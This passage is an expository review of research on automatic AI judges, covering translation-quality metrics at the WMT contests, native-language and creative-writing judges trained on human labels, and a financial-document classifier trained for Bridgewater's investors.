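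Google's MetricX-25 also predicts a score, but it starts from Gemma 3, a general-purpose language model with 12 billion parameters, over twenty times as many as COMET-22. Google trained it on ratings from 2015 to 2023, first using direct assessments put on a common scale to adjust for strict and lenient raters. It then trained the model on a mixture of direct assessments and scores based on marked errors. An indicator in the input specifies which kind of score to predict.

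### Professional translators and crowd workers

The marked errors come from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An annotator, normally a professional translator, highlights each error, names its type and rates it as minor or major. A formula then calculates the score, so the annotator doesn't have to choose a number on a scale. In the WMT version, a minor error generally subtracts one point and a major error five, so a translation with one major and two minor errors scores −7.

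Freitag, Foster and colleagues tested how much this changes the verdicts in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). Professional translators who could see the whole document used MQM to annotate the output of the best systems from the 2020 contest, from English into German and from Chinese into English. Their ranking of the systems differed substantially from the one based on crowd workers' scores. They also clearly preferred human translations to machine ones, a preference that was largely absent from the crowd's scores. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did, so a researcher who used the crowd's scores as the standard would have underrated those metrics.

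The crowd workers gave overall scores and did not mark errors, so the two groups differed in method as well as skill. Freitag and colleagues also had professionals and crowd workers rate translations on the same simple numerical scale, and the professionals' ratings were closer to the MQM results. This suggests that expertise matters even without error marking. Narayanan's comparison of experts and crowd workers on summaries, described earlier, supports the same conclusion.

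COMET-22 was trained mostly on direct assessments, many of them by people who were not professional translators, so its results are only partly evidence about expert labels. MetricX-25 is a better example, although most of its labels are also direct assessments.

### Ranking systems and scoring sentences

Prompted models entered the contest in 2023, when Kocmi and Federmann introduced GEMBA, which asked GPT-4 and other OpenAI models to score a translation. It ranked whole translation systems more accurately than any trained metric. A later version, GEMBA-MQM, asked the model to list errors and their severity. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, note that the early prompting methods were weak at judging individual segments, the sentences or short passages that the contest divides its texts into. In the 2024 contest, which covered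 three language pairs, metrics fine-tuned on human ratings still did well, even on translations by large language models.

The 2025 results were very different. The organisers prompted 12 general-purpose models with a standard template and no examples, and compared them with trained metrics and some older baselines. For whole systems, they used soft pairwise accuracy, which checks whether a judge's scores support the same conclusion as the human ratings about which of two systems is better, and with similar confidence. Ordinary pairwise accuracy gave almost identical figures. For segments, they counted how often the judge agreed with the annotator that one translation of a passage was better than another, or that the two were tied. These are averages over the 14 language pairs that had human references:

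| Judge | How it works | Sees a reference | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | prompted | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | prompted | no | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 (GPT-4.1 mini) | prompted ten times | no | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| MetricX-25-QE, 12 billion | trained on ratings | no | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| MetricX-25-Ref, 12 billion | trained on ratings | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22, 0.55 billion | trained on ratings | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
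| YiSi-1 | no training on ratings | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |

GPT-4.1 was about 14 points better than COMET-22 at ranking systems and 5 points worse on individual segments. A judge can be better at one task and worse at the other because averaging removes random errors but leaves consistent ones. Suppose system A's translations are 2 points better than system B's on average, although on any one sentence either may be 20 points ahead. One judge makes random errors of about 20 points on every translation. Another is usually accurate to within a few points but scores B's translations 3 points too high because of their style. The second judge will be right more often about single sentences. Over 1,000 sentences, the first judge's errors average out to less than a point, so it will almost certainly put A ahead, while the second will put B ahead by about a point however many sentences are scored.

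Prompted judges may have consistent preferences too. Kim and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 mini to check the 2026 translations separately for errors of fluency, accuracy and consistency. Human translators who had edited machine output came first, with an average rank of 1.3. Those who had translated from scratch averaged 13.3, below many of the machines. The edited translations may have been more polished, or the judge may have favoured translations that stayed close to the original's structure.

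The segment scores in the table also depend on how the contest treats ties. One of the organisers' control metrics uses only the original text, so it gives every translation of a passage the same score. It is correct only when the annotator's scores are tied, so its score of 0.193 means that about 19% of the human comparisons were ties. A judge that guessed at random and never declared a tie would be right on half of the other 81%, for a score of about 0.40. Claude 4 scored 0.352, which is hard to explain unless it gave the same mark to many translations that the annotator scored differently.

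A prompted model that tends to answer with round numbers such as 85 or 90 will produce many ties. The contest's scoring method can't separate two identical scores, though it can treat two similar ones as tied. The ties matter little when scores are averaged over a whole system. GEMBA-v2 combines ten scores for each segment, which breaks many of the ties, and it did better on segments than GPT-4.1 despite using a smaller and cheaper model. A judge trained on philosophical critiques dealt with the same problem by averaging the probabilities of ten digits.

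Access to a reference translation explains some of the remaining differences in score. TASER, a judge based on OpenAI's o3, scored 0.549 on segments when it had a reference and 0.499 when it didn't. COMET-22 had a reference and GPT-4.1 didn't, so the 5-point difference between them may have little to do with training on human ratings. Among the judges in the table that worked without a reference, GEMBA-v2 did slightly better than MetricX-25-QE on segments and far better on systems.

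Size made little difference among the trained metrics. With a reference, MetricX-25 was 1.8 points better than COMET-22 on systems and no better on segments. COMET-22 also ranked systems more accurately than the five prompted models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the best of which scored 0.667. However, COMET-22 again had the advantage of a reference.

### Old labels and new translations

YiSi-1 had the best segment score of all 2025 entrants without training on human ratings. It uses vectors from an existing language model to match the words of a translation to those of the reference. BERTScore works in a similar way with XLM-RoBERTa, the encoder family that COMET-22 uses, and scored 0.770 on systems and 0.553 on segments. COMET-22, which was trained on years of human ratings, scored 0.709 and 0.539. These results give little evidence that the ratings helped, though BERTScore and COMET-22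 also use the encoder differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

One possible explanation is that the test had become less like the training data. Until 2024 the segments were single sentences. In 2025 they were longer passages, which the organisers chose because they were hard to translate, and many of the 16 language pairs were new to the contest. Lavie and colleagues suggest that these changes may have contributed but say that the result needs more analysis. Alon Lavie, one of the organisers, told the trade publication Slator that metrics trained on older data, particularly COMET, had underperformed because they had absorbed biases from that data.

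The translation systems had changed as well. Some now generate many candidate translations and keep the one that a trained metric scores highest. The metric's mistakes then consistently favour that system, and averaging can't remove them. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that rankings based on automatic metrics may favour such systems. Lavie and colleagues recalculated the results on a selection of translation systems to check the effect of this optimisation. COMET-22's score on systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and that of MetricX-25's main entry from 0.711 to 0.756, while GEMBA-v2's rose only from 0.811 to 0.819. GEMBA-v2's lead over COMET-22 therefore halved, from 10 points to 5, and the remaining gap needs another explanation.

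More direct evidence shows that trained metrics, like general-purpose judges, lose accuracy in new domains. Zouhar and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024), had biomedical translations in 11 language pairs annotated for errors. Metrics fine-tuned on human ratings lost much more accuracy on these translations than metrics that count matching words or metrics that use a language model without training on ratings.

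There is less evidence for languages with few labels. The 2025 contest had two language pairs without reference translations, English to Italian and English to Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. Averaged over the two, MetricX-25 scored 0.583 on systems, against 0.725 for GPT-4.1 and 0.764 for GEMBA-v2. A control metric scored 0.593 using only the translation, with no way to compare its meaning with the original. On segments, MetricX-25 was level with GEMBA-v2, at 0.514 and 0.512. Because the scores are averages, we can't tell how much of MetricX-25's weakness on systems was due to Maasai. Researchers who submitted specially designed tests found that automatic judges of all kinds agreed poorly with people on low-resource languages, and that fluent but irrelevant text could mislead them.

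### The 2026 contest

In 2026 annotators saw three translations side by side, marked the errors and then gave each translation a score from 0 to 100. The organisers also changed the measure for segments, correlating the difference between a judge's scores for two translations with the difference between the annotators' scores. A judge that gives two translations the same score is no longer simply counted as wrong, so coarse scores lower its result less than in 2025.

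*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent on its own translation models, reproduces some of the official results for eight priority language pairs. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a prompted model whose size Google has not disclosed, scored 0.736 on segments and 0.924 on systems. The trained metric COMET-22 scored 0.610 and 0.862, and xCOMET-XXL, a much larger trained metric with about 10.7 billion parameters, scored only 0.540 and 0.822. Prompted models had overtaken these two trained metrics on segments too. The new measure, better models and a change in the references, which were now edited or automatically selected machine translations, may all have contributed.

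Training on ratings seems to have helped more this time. BERTScore, which used the same encoder as COMET-22 but no ratings, scored 0.496 on segments, 0.11 below COMET-22, and about the same as COMET-22 on systems. A large prompted judge, based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, also scored below COMET-22 on segments, at 0.510, though it worked without a reference translation and was slightly better on systems.

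More detailed instructions hardly helped the best models. Tencent gave Gemini 3.6 Flash a rubric that made it identify each error and its severity before scoring. The model's segment score rose from 0.736 to 0.744, and its system score fell from 0.924 to 0.920.

Tencent's selection does not show how well the best small judges did, because COMET-22 was already four years old and the table leaves out most of the other entries. The organisers' report is subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators", which suggests that some smaller models came close to the top.

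Those models need not have been trained on ratings. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) prompted open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to produce a score, a list of errors and a corrected translation in a single answer. These models' rankings of translation systems agreed with human judgements more closely than those of traditional neural metrics and fine-tuned models. In the 2025 contest, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model with an automatically optimised prompt scored 0.760 at the system level, compared with 0.711 for MetricX-25.

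Human raters are also far from consistent on this task. Tencent had ten annotators with degrees or training in English score 651 translations between Chinese and English, three of each source text. English translation experts then revised the scores, and Tencent used the averages of the revised scores as the standard. Given two translations of the same text, the annotators picked the one with the higher standard score 54.7% of the time on average, and the best annotator reached 61.3%. Tencent's judge, which averages scores from two large prompted models, reached 59.9%. The annotators had some advantage because the standard was based on their scores.

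### Native-like writing in 47 languages

Fluent writing can still sound foreign, or refer to customs that nobody in the reader's country follows. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset to test whether judges notice such problems. Unlike J1, whose judges were trained on synthetic pairs, it uses human labels. Native speakers from the relevant regions graded pairs of AI answers from 1 to 5 on fluency, tone, local tone or local factual accuracy. The dataset has 6,423 pairs in 47 language varieties, including several kinds of English and Spanish. At least three people graded each pair, and one or two expert annotators per language gave feedback and supplied the final grades for some of the answers.

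Seeing both answers together improved the models' accuracy far more than seeing graded examples did. When GPT-4.1 graded answers one at a time, its grades implied the right outcome (a win for either answer, or a tie) for 41.7% of pairs, compared with a third for uniform random guessing. Three graded examples raised this to 44.0%, while showing the model both answers together raised it to 59.2%. Seeing both answers also raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, from 40.5% to 57.1%. The models still graded each answer and never had to name a winner, so the gain came from seeing the other answer.

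Whitehouse and colleagues then trained two models on about 4,400 pairs, showing them both answers in each pair. The larger model, Llama 4 Scout, has 109 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.7% | 60.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.0% | 62.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to give grades without reasoning, and it made Qwen3-4B worse. The judge of philosophical critiques had improved without reasoning, but it was trained on a distribution over neighbouring digits rather than one correct grade. Reinforcement learning let the models reason before grading. They received one point for each correct grade, half a point for a grade that was one too high or too low, and another point for putting the two answers in the right order.

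After reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter judge was 0.8 points more accurate than the prompted GPT-4.1. The two were roughly equal, since each score has a margin of error of about 2.3 points on the 1,766 test pairs. The original gap was only 2.1 points, so the percentage of it that was closed isn't very meaningful. The comparison is otherwise reasonably fair to GPT-4.1, which had the same human-written grading guidelines. Scout gained more than twice as much as Qwen3-4B from the same labels.

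Training helped least with local facts. On that dimension, reinforcement learning improved Qwen3-4B's grading by 0.6 points at best, and made it worse when the model trained on all four dimensions together. A judge can learn from a few thousand grades what native speakers mean by a natural tone, but those grades contain very little information about what people in a given country eat on a particular holiday. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest giving judges access to search instead.

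A judge trained only on English labels did worse than the baseline across the 47 language varieties. Qwen3-4B trained on labels in every language judged 82% of pairs correctly in Turkish and 38% in Bangladeshi Bengali. The amount of text that exists in each language did not fully explain the differences in accuracy between languages. Each variety had fewer than 40 test pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of about 16 points, and some of the variation is due to chance.

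Whitehouse and colleagues describe the trained Scout judge as on a par with human annotators. The annotators' agreement was 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This can't be compared with Scout's 62.6% accuracy, which is how often the judge correctly identified the winner or a tie. A later experiment compares the judge with people more directly. The researchers used the small trained judge to improve another model's writing, then had both Scout and human raters grade answers from before and after in ten languages. Scout's grades rose by 0.86 points on the five-point scale, and the human raters' grades rose by 0.36.

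## Prose edited by professional writers

Translators often correct a machine's draft instead of grading it, and each correction produces a pair of texts, the draft and a better version. The translator makes changes to improve the draft, whereas someone comparing two finished translations may be unsure which is better. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats corrected translations as preferences "by construction". *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) applies the same idea to creative writing. Its small judge, trained on 1,000 machine-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, beat every prompted model in the paper's comparison.

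### How an edit becomes a label

The edits come from an earlier project by the same three researchers, *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024). They took paragraphs from The New Yorker, The New York Times and an advice column, and had GPT-4o turn each one into a writing instruction. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then wrote new paragraphs from the instructions. Writers rewrote any passage they thought weak and labelled each edit with one of seven faults, such as cliché, purple prose or unnecessary exposition. In a paragraph about waiting in a car during a storm, one writer cut a clause about the rain "drumming out a rhythm that seemed to match the beat of my heart". The paragraph scored 3.3 out of 10 before editing and 7.0 after.

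In a pilot, editing took four to six minutes per paragraph, and writers earned $75 for 25 paragraphs. At those rates, 1,000 pairs would take 67 to 100 hours and cost $3,000. Choosing between two finished paragraphs would be quicker, but editing also produces the second paragraph and shows where the first needed changes. A company that already pays people to correct machine drafts gets these pairs at no extra cost.

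The drawback is that the edited version always wins. The writers scored each paragraph before and after editing it themselves, and never gave the edited version a lower score. Because the loser is always unedited machine prose, a judge could do well in training by learning only to recognise machine prose.

Edits also stay close to the draft. *StalePO* (2026) measured this on 24,220 passages translated from English into Hindi by counting the word changes needed to turn one text into another, relative to its length. The human-corrected translations were 0.43 away from their drafts and 0.52 away from a newer model's translations. This closeness helps train a judge on wording, because both versions of a paragraph tell the same story. But someone fixing sentences will seldom replace a dull plot, so the edits provide little training in recognizing one.

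### The writing quality benchmark

Chakrabarty and colleagues turned each edited paragraph into four training records. Two are for choosing the better version, one for each order of the versions, and two are for scoring a single version. The main judge is ModernBERT-Large, an encoder with about 0.4 billion parameters that can either score one paragraph or choose between two. Training on both kinds of record worked better than training on either alone.

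The researchers tested the judges on a benchmark that combines five datasets:

| Dataset | What the pairs compare | Who decided the winner | Distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art or Artifice | New Yorker stories and AI stories | three experts | 72 |
| LAMP-test | AI drafts, AI edits and human edits | three professional writers | 603 |
| Style Mimic | award-winning authors and students imitating them | nobody: the author wins | 150 |
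| Synthetic Mirror | New Yorker fiction and AI imitations | nobody: the author wins | 560 |
| LM Arena | AI responses | visitors to a website | 1,959 |

The published total is 4,729 pairs because the first four datasets include every pair in both orders. Experts compared the texts in only 675 of the 3,344 distinct pairs. In another 710, the label is based on the author's reputation.

| Judge | Accuracy |
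|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Large, trained on edits | 74.3% |
| Pangram, a detector of AI-written text | 65.0% |
| Skywork, a general reward model with 8 billion parameters | 60.5% |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o without examples | 40.9% |

Other prompted models, including the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, also scored below 50% or a few points above it. GPT-4o did worse than guessing because it tended to rate machine prose above human prose. In one case, a model rated its own paragraph above one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. Five examples reduced this bias, but adding more did not reduce it further.

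The encoder also outscored versions of Llama 3.1 70B that the researchers had fine-tuned on the same edits. That doesn't show that a smaller model is better at this task, because the researchers trained all of the encoder's parameters but used a form of LoRA for Llama, and they used different losses for the two models.

All the judges did badly on LM Arena, where DeepSeek-R1 had the best accuracy, 57%. Voters on such sites may want different things. *SlopBench* (2026) cites an analysis of 115 voters whose individual rankings of models had an average correlation of 0.04 with the overall ranking. Another way of calculating the individual rankings gave 0.43, so the first figure may overstate the disagreement.

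### Stories ranked by Reddit votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used far more labels and no experts. Its pairs come from a Reddit forum where people write stories from prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. The training set has 43,827 pairs from before 2023, and the test set has 2,480 later ones.

Earlier stories have longer to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the story with more votes was also the later one. They required at least 10 votes for each story and a clear difference between the two. They also removed pairs until longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. This filtering mattered more than the number of pairs. Models with 1 billion parameters trained on 395,000 or 1.03 million less carefully filtered pairs levelled off at 65% to 70% accuracy, and without the length filter they strongly preferred longer stories.

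| Judge | Accuracy on LitBench |
|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, trained on the votes | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, prompted | 58.1% |

The small model started 15 points behind Claude and gained about 20 from training, so it finished about 5 points ahead. With 2,480 test pairs, the margin of error on each score is under two points. The comparison is reasonably fair to the prompted models, because the researchers tried several prompts for each family, including some that asked which story would get more votes on Reddit. But none of the prompts contained labelled stories.

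Among trained judges that answered with a single letter, models with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters did about as well as the larger ones. Training the judges to reason before answering, by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1, reduced their accuracy to 72%.

The results with human readers were much weaker. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote stories for 40 prompts, and the trained Llama judge picked the best and worst of 64 for each prompt. When 46 crowd workers compared these pairs, they chose the story the judge had ranked best 56.4% of the time. With 10 to 13 people per pair, the margin of error is at least four points, so the judge probably did better than chance, but not by much. The best and worst of 64 stories should be easier to tell apart than two stories ranked next to each other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on this test.

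### What the experts' edits add

The published version of *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) also tests its best judge on the writing quality benchmark. The judge picked the right text in 66.8% of the Style Mimic pairs, where people wrote both texts. On the other four datasets its accuracy was between 47% and 54%. It chose New Yorker fiction over AI imitations only half the time. Its average over the five datasets was 53%, compared with 74.3% for a judge trained on about 2% as many pairs.

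The writers' expertise is only one possible reason for the difference between the judges. The Reddit judge was trained only on stories by people, while the other was trained on prose by GPT-4o, Claude and Llama, taken from the same collection as LAMP-test. A fair test of the effect of expertise would have professional writers and Reddit readers label the same pairs, then train one judge on each set of labels.

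Reddit voters and professional writers seem to reward different things. Reddit's winning stories often have a twist or a good joke. Fein and colleagues found that witty or darkly humorous dialogue predicted success in the votes, while long explanations of an invented world predicted failure. The professional writers were mostly improving sentences, so a judge trained on their edits has learned what they dislike in machine prose rather than which stories people will enjoy.

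### Writing quality or machine style

Pangram's score shows how far a judge can get on the writing quality benchmark by spotting machine prose. All the pairs in Synthetic Mirror and a quarter of those in Art or Artifice match a human text with a machine text, and Pangram is almost always right on these. A judge that got them all right and guessed on the rest would score about 62%. The edit-trained judge scored 12 points higher, so it must have learned something besides how to spot machine prose. Some of the extra accuracy could still come from weaker signs of machine prose, since a paragraph sounds less like a machine after a person has edited it.

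Chakrabarty and colleagues ran a test with nine professional writers that used no human-written texts. Models wrote 100 drafts and 20 edited versions of each, and the researchers discarded versions that the judge scored below the draft. Three writers then ranked the draft, a randomly chosen edit and the edit the judge scored highest. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58 respectively, where 1 is best. The writers only slightly preferred a random edit to the draft, so a general preference for edited text would explain little of the judge's success.

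Overall, the judge agreed with the writers on 66% of comparisons. An individual writer agreed with it 55% of the time when its scores for two texts differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A user could therefore trust the judge when the scores are far apart and send the close cases to a person.

The judge may have been picking the edits that sounded least machine-written, much as the judge of philosophical critiques may have learned to mark down model-written ones. The writers would probably have liked those edits too, because the seven faults are the usual faults of machine prose. Once models stop making these mistakes, it will be easier to tell whether the judge was recognizing better prose or only prose that sounded less machine-written.

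A later version of the judge is weaker evidence, because its new training labels depended entirely on who had written the text. The researchers added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors to the training data, all with a score of 10, and 80 by students in graduate writing programmes, all with 7.5. This made the judge even more likely to learn to recognise human authors. It gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and various language models between 4.8 and 6.6.

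*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) provides an outside test of the edit-trained judge. Annotators marked problems in texts and decided whether each text was "slop", meaning low-quality AI writing. The judge's scores correlated with these verdicts at only 0.25 on news articles and 0.15 on a second collection. For news, they correlated more strongly with the number of marked problems, at 0.48. Apparently, the judge had learned some of what bothers readers, but much of what it learned from creative writing did not carry over to these texts.

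Prompted models also struggle when both texts are AI-written, so a preference for machine prose doesn't fully explain their poor results. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), by ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, has 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts in English and Chinese. The researchers removed texts with obvious errors, and trained annotators then scored the rest for creativity. Prompted models averaged 53.9%, and the best reached 68.7% in English. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose trained judge with 7 billion parameters that reasons before choosing, scored 81.8%.

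That last result needs to be replicated. Two closely related judges, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, scored only 57% and 63% in English. The published results also contain nearly identical rows for two unrelated reward models, which suggests a copying error.

### Newer judges

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 judges with 3 to 14 billion parameters on LitBench and on the LM Arena part of the writing quality benchmark. The highest LitBench score was 69.8%, well below 78%. A 14-billion-parameter model related to the judge that did so well in *Beyond Correctness* scored 65.1%. These are general-purpose judges. Even for the ones that Li and colleagues trained, the training data mixed Reddit stories with subjects such as code and mathematics.

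Their own method uses written criticism as well as verdicts. Of 60,000 training pairs, 12,000 came with a person's critique. A helper model learned from these critiques to list the points a good judgement should cover. Training then rewarded the judge for covering those points as well as for choosing the right answer. On LM Arena, this raised the accuracy of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 59.6% to 65.2%, compared with 61.9% when training rewarded only correct verdicts and the right format. Both trained versions beat 57%, the best score in 2025, so noisy votes were not the only reason for the earlier low scores.

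A small judge trained without expert labels can also come close to a larger one at judging writing. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) trained a judge with 7 billion parameters on labels that the researchers constructed. On the measure that separated the judges most, it scored 78.0, compared with 78.7 for a prompted Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 60.9 for a prompted one with 7 billion. The task was to judge whether a text met detailed requirements, which is easier to define than whether it is well written.

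*UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% accuracy on LitBench for a trained judge that writes a critique before choosing, so reasoning need not reduce accuracy as it did in the original experiments. The prompted model used for comparison is still Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 73.1%. Anthropic released that model in February 2025 and has since released much stronger ones, so the trained judges may no longer be ahead.

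## Financial documents sorted by investors

An investment firm only needs a judge that agrees with its own investors, whereas whoever builds a judge of fiction has to choose between Reddit voters and professional writers, who want different things from a story. In June 2026, the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates described such a judge. Its research group, AIA Labs, trained an open model using Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* reports that the trained model matched the investors' answer 84.7% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the best prompted model.

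The trained model, Qwen3-235B, is large. It has 235 billion parameters and uses about 22 billion of them for each token. That is almost nine times as many parameters as the judge of philosophical critiques has, and almost 600 times as many as the encoder that was trained on writers' edits. The comparison models were versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, whose developers do not disclose model sizes.

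### Six tasks from an investor's day

| Material | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|
| Financial articles | Is this relevant to a senior investment professional? |
| Central bank documents | Does this signal which way interest rates will move? |
| Research documents, with an investor's question | Does this help to answer the question? |
| Regular research reports | Is this all boilerplate (repeated standard text), or does it include one-off analysis? If so, on what page does the analysis end? |
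| Other documents | Where does the boilerplate begin? |
| Emails | Where does the boilerplate begin? |

Investors find these decisions trivial but have trouble explaining them. For example, they would skip an article headlined "Trump insists Greenland is his" but read one about US stocks falling after Trump threatened China with new tariffs, although both mix geopolitics with finance.

The study's labels are categories and positions in a text. No investor compared two articles and picked the one more worth reading, so the study does not test training on comparisons. Categories suit a filter, which has to decide whether to show each article. A judge trained on comparisons could rank the day's articles, but someone would still have to choose a cutoff.

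Accuracy is the average over all six tasks. For the first three tasks, which only require a classification, the researchers also calculated an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of documents the model marks as relevant that really are) and recall (the share of relevant documents it finds). For example, a precision of 80% and a recall of 60% give an F1 score of 69%. F1 can make a model look better than it is when most documents are relevant. If 80% of them are, a model that marks everything as relevant has an F1 score of 89%.

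### How investors checked the labels

AIA Labs first bought labels from vendors whose workers were not experts, and models trained on those labels did poorly. When the researchers read a model's reasoning, they realised that the labels were often wrong. Investors' time is expensive, so the researchers wanted them to review only the doubtful examples. To find these, they trained a model on the vendors' labels and had it answer the same examples. An investor re-evaluated each example where the model's answer differed from the label. A model should be able to reproduce the labels it was trained on, so a mismatch suggests that the example is hard or the label is wrong.

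This method is better at catching isolated mistakes than consistent ones. If one worker marks a story about tariffs as irrelevant by mistake, the model has probably seen many similar stories with the opposite label, and its prediction will differ from the worker's label. If all the workers mark small share offerings as relevant, the model will learn to do the same, and investors will never see those examples. The method also fails if the model has memorised its training data. After twelve epochs, the judge of philosophical critiques fitted its training ratings almost perfectly, and the predictions of a model like that would differ from very few labels.

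A later project that shares one researcher with the financial study suggests that a model can miss many errors. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) checked 2,500 examples of questions translated into database queries. OpenAI's o3 was right 90.6% of the time when it flagged an error, but it caught only 24.5% of the errors that human experts flagged. o3 audited the examples without first being trained on them, so the figure for the financial labels could be quite different.

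Qwen3-235B, the model AIA Labs used for the financial tasks, did 16% better on one test when Zhu and colleagues trained it on the corrected database examples instead of the originals. Earlier studies had found that this kind of training tolerates wrong labels well. Bridgewater (2026) argues that those studies overestimated the tolerance because their filters for collecting wrong answers to mathematics problems let through some right ones.

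For the financial tasks, the researchers do not report how many labels the investors changed or how much this improved accuracy. They also do not report how often two investors agree, so the agreement ceiling is unknown.

### How much an expert-written prompt recovered

With a prompt that simply stated each task, the GPT, Claude and Gemini models averaged about 50% accuracy. Bridgewater's experts then wrote proper instructions and suggested changes to some of the tasks. For example, a small company's first sale of shares is financial news, but it rarely matters to an investor who follows whole economies. The experts therefore replaced the two categories for articles with three: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. These changes raised average accuracy to the mid-70s. Automatic methods of improving the prompts did not raise it further, and the best model reached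 78.2%.

The trained model scored about 35 points higher than the simple prompts, and adding the experts' instructions to the prompt closed about 25 points of that gap. That is roughly 70% of the gap, or 80% for the best prompted model. Comparing the trained model only with simple prompts would therefore overstate the benefit of training, since asking the experts to write down what they wanted achieves most of the gain.

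Instructions do not always help this much. Tencent's detailed rubric for judging translations hardly improved Gemini's scores. The standards for a good translation are much the same everywhere, so Gemini's training had presumably covered most of the rubric already. It could not have covered the fact that Bridgewater's investors find small share offerings uninteresting.

The remaining 6.5 points matter to Bridgewater, whose investors wanted at least 80% accuracy before they would trust a system in their daily work. The trained model made 29.8% fewer errors than the best prompted one. The researchers do not give the size of the test set. If each model had been tested on a separate sample of about 270 documents or more, a gap of 6.5 points would exceed its margin of error. Testing both on the same documents would usually require fewer.

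### The training steps

The researchers began with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with its group's average. This raised Qwen's accuracy from 44.8% to 73.5%, which was still below the best prompted model's. They then made three changes.

One change was to the order of the examples. They trained on a batch from each of the six tasks in turn, rather than mixing the tasks in every batch or finishing one task before starting the next.

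The researchers also replaced the loss with CISPO. The answers used in an update may come from a slightly older version of the model, so the loss gives each token a weight. This weight is the token's probability under the current version divided by its probability under the older one. A token whose probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.4 has a weight of 4 and could dominate the update. CISPO limits how far the weights can go above or below 1, and the researchers set a different limit for each direction.

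The third change was on-policy distillation, which compares the model's answers with what a second model, the teacher, would have written. The reward for each answer becomes

r = reward − β × average(ln p_model − ln p_teacher)

where p is the probability that each model gives to a token, the average is over the tokens in the answer, and β sets the size of the penalty. The model then learns from the difference between r and the group's average r. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model writes two right answers and a wrong one. The average differences from the teacher are 0.5 and 2 for the right answers and 0.5 for the wrong one. The values of r are 0.95, 0.80 and −0.05, and their average is 0.57. Training therefore favours both right answers, but it favours the one closer to the teacher more strongly. Unlike plain GRPO, this method also lets the model learn from a group in which every answer is right,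 because the penalties differ.

In distillation, a small model usually learns from a stronger one, but here the teacher was an earlier version of the same model. Every 20 steps, the researchers made the current version the new teacher if it had set a new record on validation data. The teacher added no outside knowledge of investing, so the model's information about the investors' preferences had to come from the labels and the prompts.

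| Version of Qwen3-235B | Accuracy, six tasks | F1, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.8% | 55.2% |
| Plain GRPO | 73.5% | 89.0% |
| Final recipe | 84.7% | 93.0% |
| Final recipe without taking tasks in turn | 72.2% | 89.0% |
| Final recipe without CISPO and its limits | 74.6% | 90.6% |
| Final recipe without distillation | 72.4% | 87.9% |
| Final recipe with the untrained model as permanent teacher | 81.6% | 89.4% |

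Removing any one of the three changes lowered accuracy by 10 to 12.5 points, or about 35 in total, yet all three together added only 11 points to plain GRPO. With any one missing, accuracy was about the same as with plain GRPO. The changes may only work in combination, or accuracy may vary a good deal between training runs. It is hard to tell which, because the researchers give a single figure for each version. Either way, the labels alone did not beat the prompted models. With a simpler training method, the same labels would have produced a judge about 5 points worse than its best rival.

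Between plain GRPO and the final recipe, average accuracy rose by 11 points, but F1 on the three classification tasks rose by only 4. If accuracy on those tasks rose by a similar amount, it must have risen by about 18 points on the other three. This is only a rough guide, because F1 and accuracy need not move together. But much of the improvement that put the trained model ahead may have come from finding where boilerplate begins or analysis ends, which takes little investment judgement.

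### Private standards and weak judgement

*GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests*, by The Decoder, says the models failed because the right answers were never public. PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street's Own Data Just Beat GPT* similarly says that the models knew enough about finance but could not know Bridgewater's private ways of working. A good analyst who had just arrived from another fund would also sort some articles wrongly in the first week, because of unfamiliarity with those practices rather than poor judgement.

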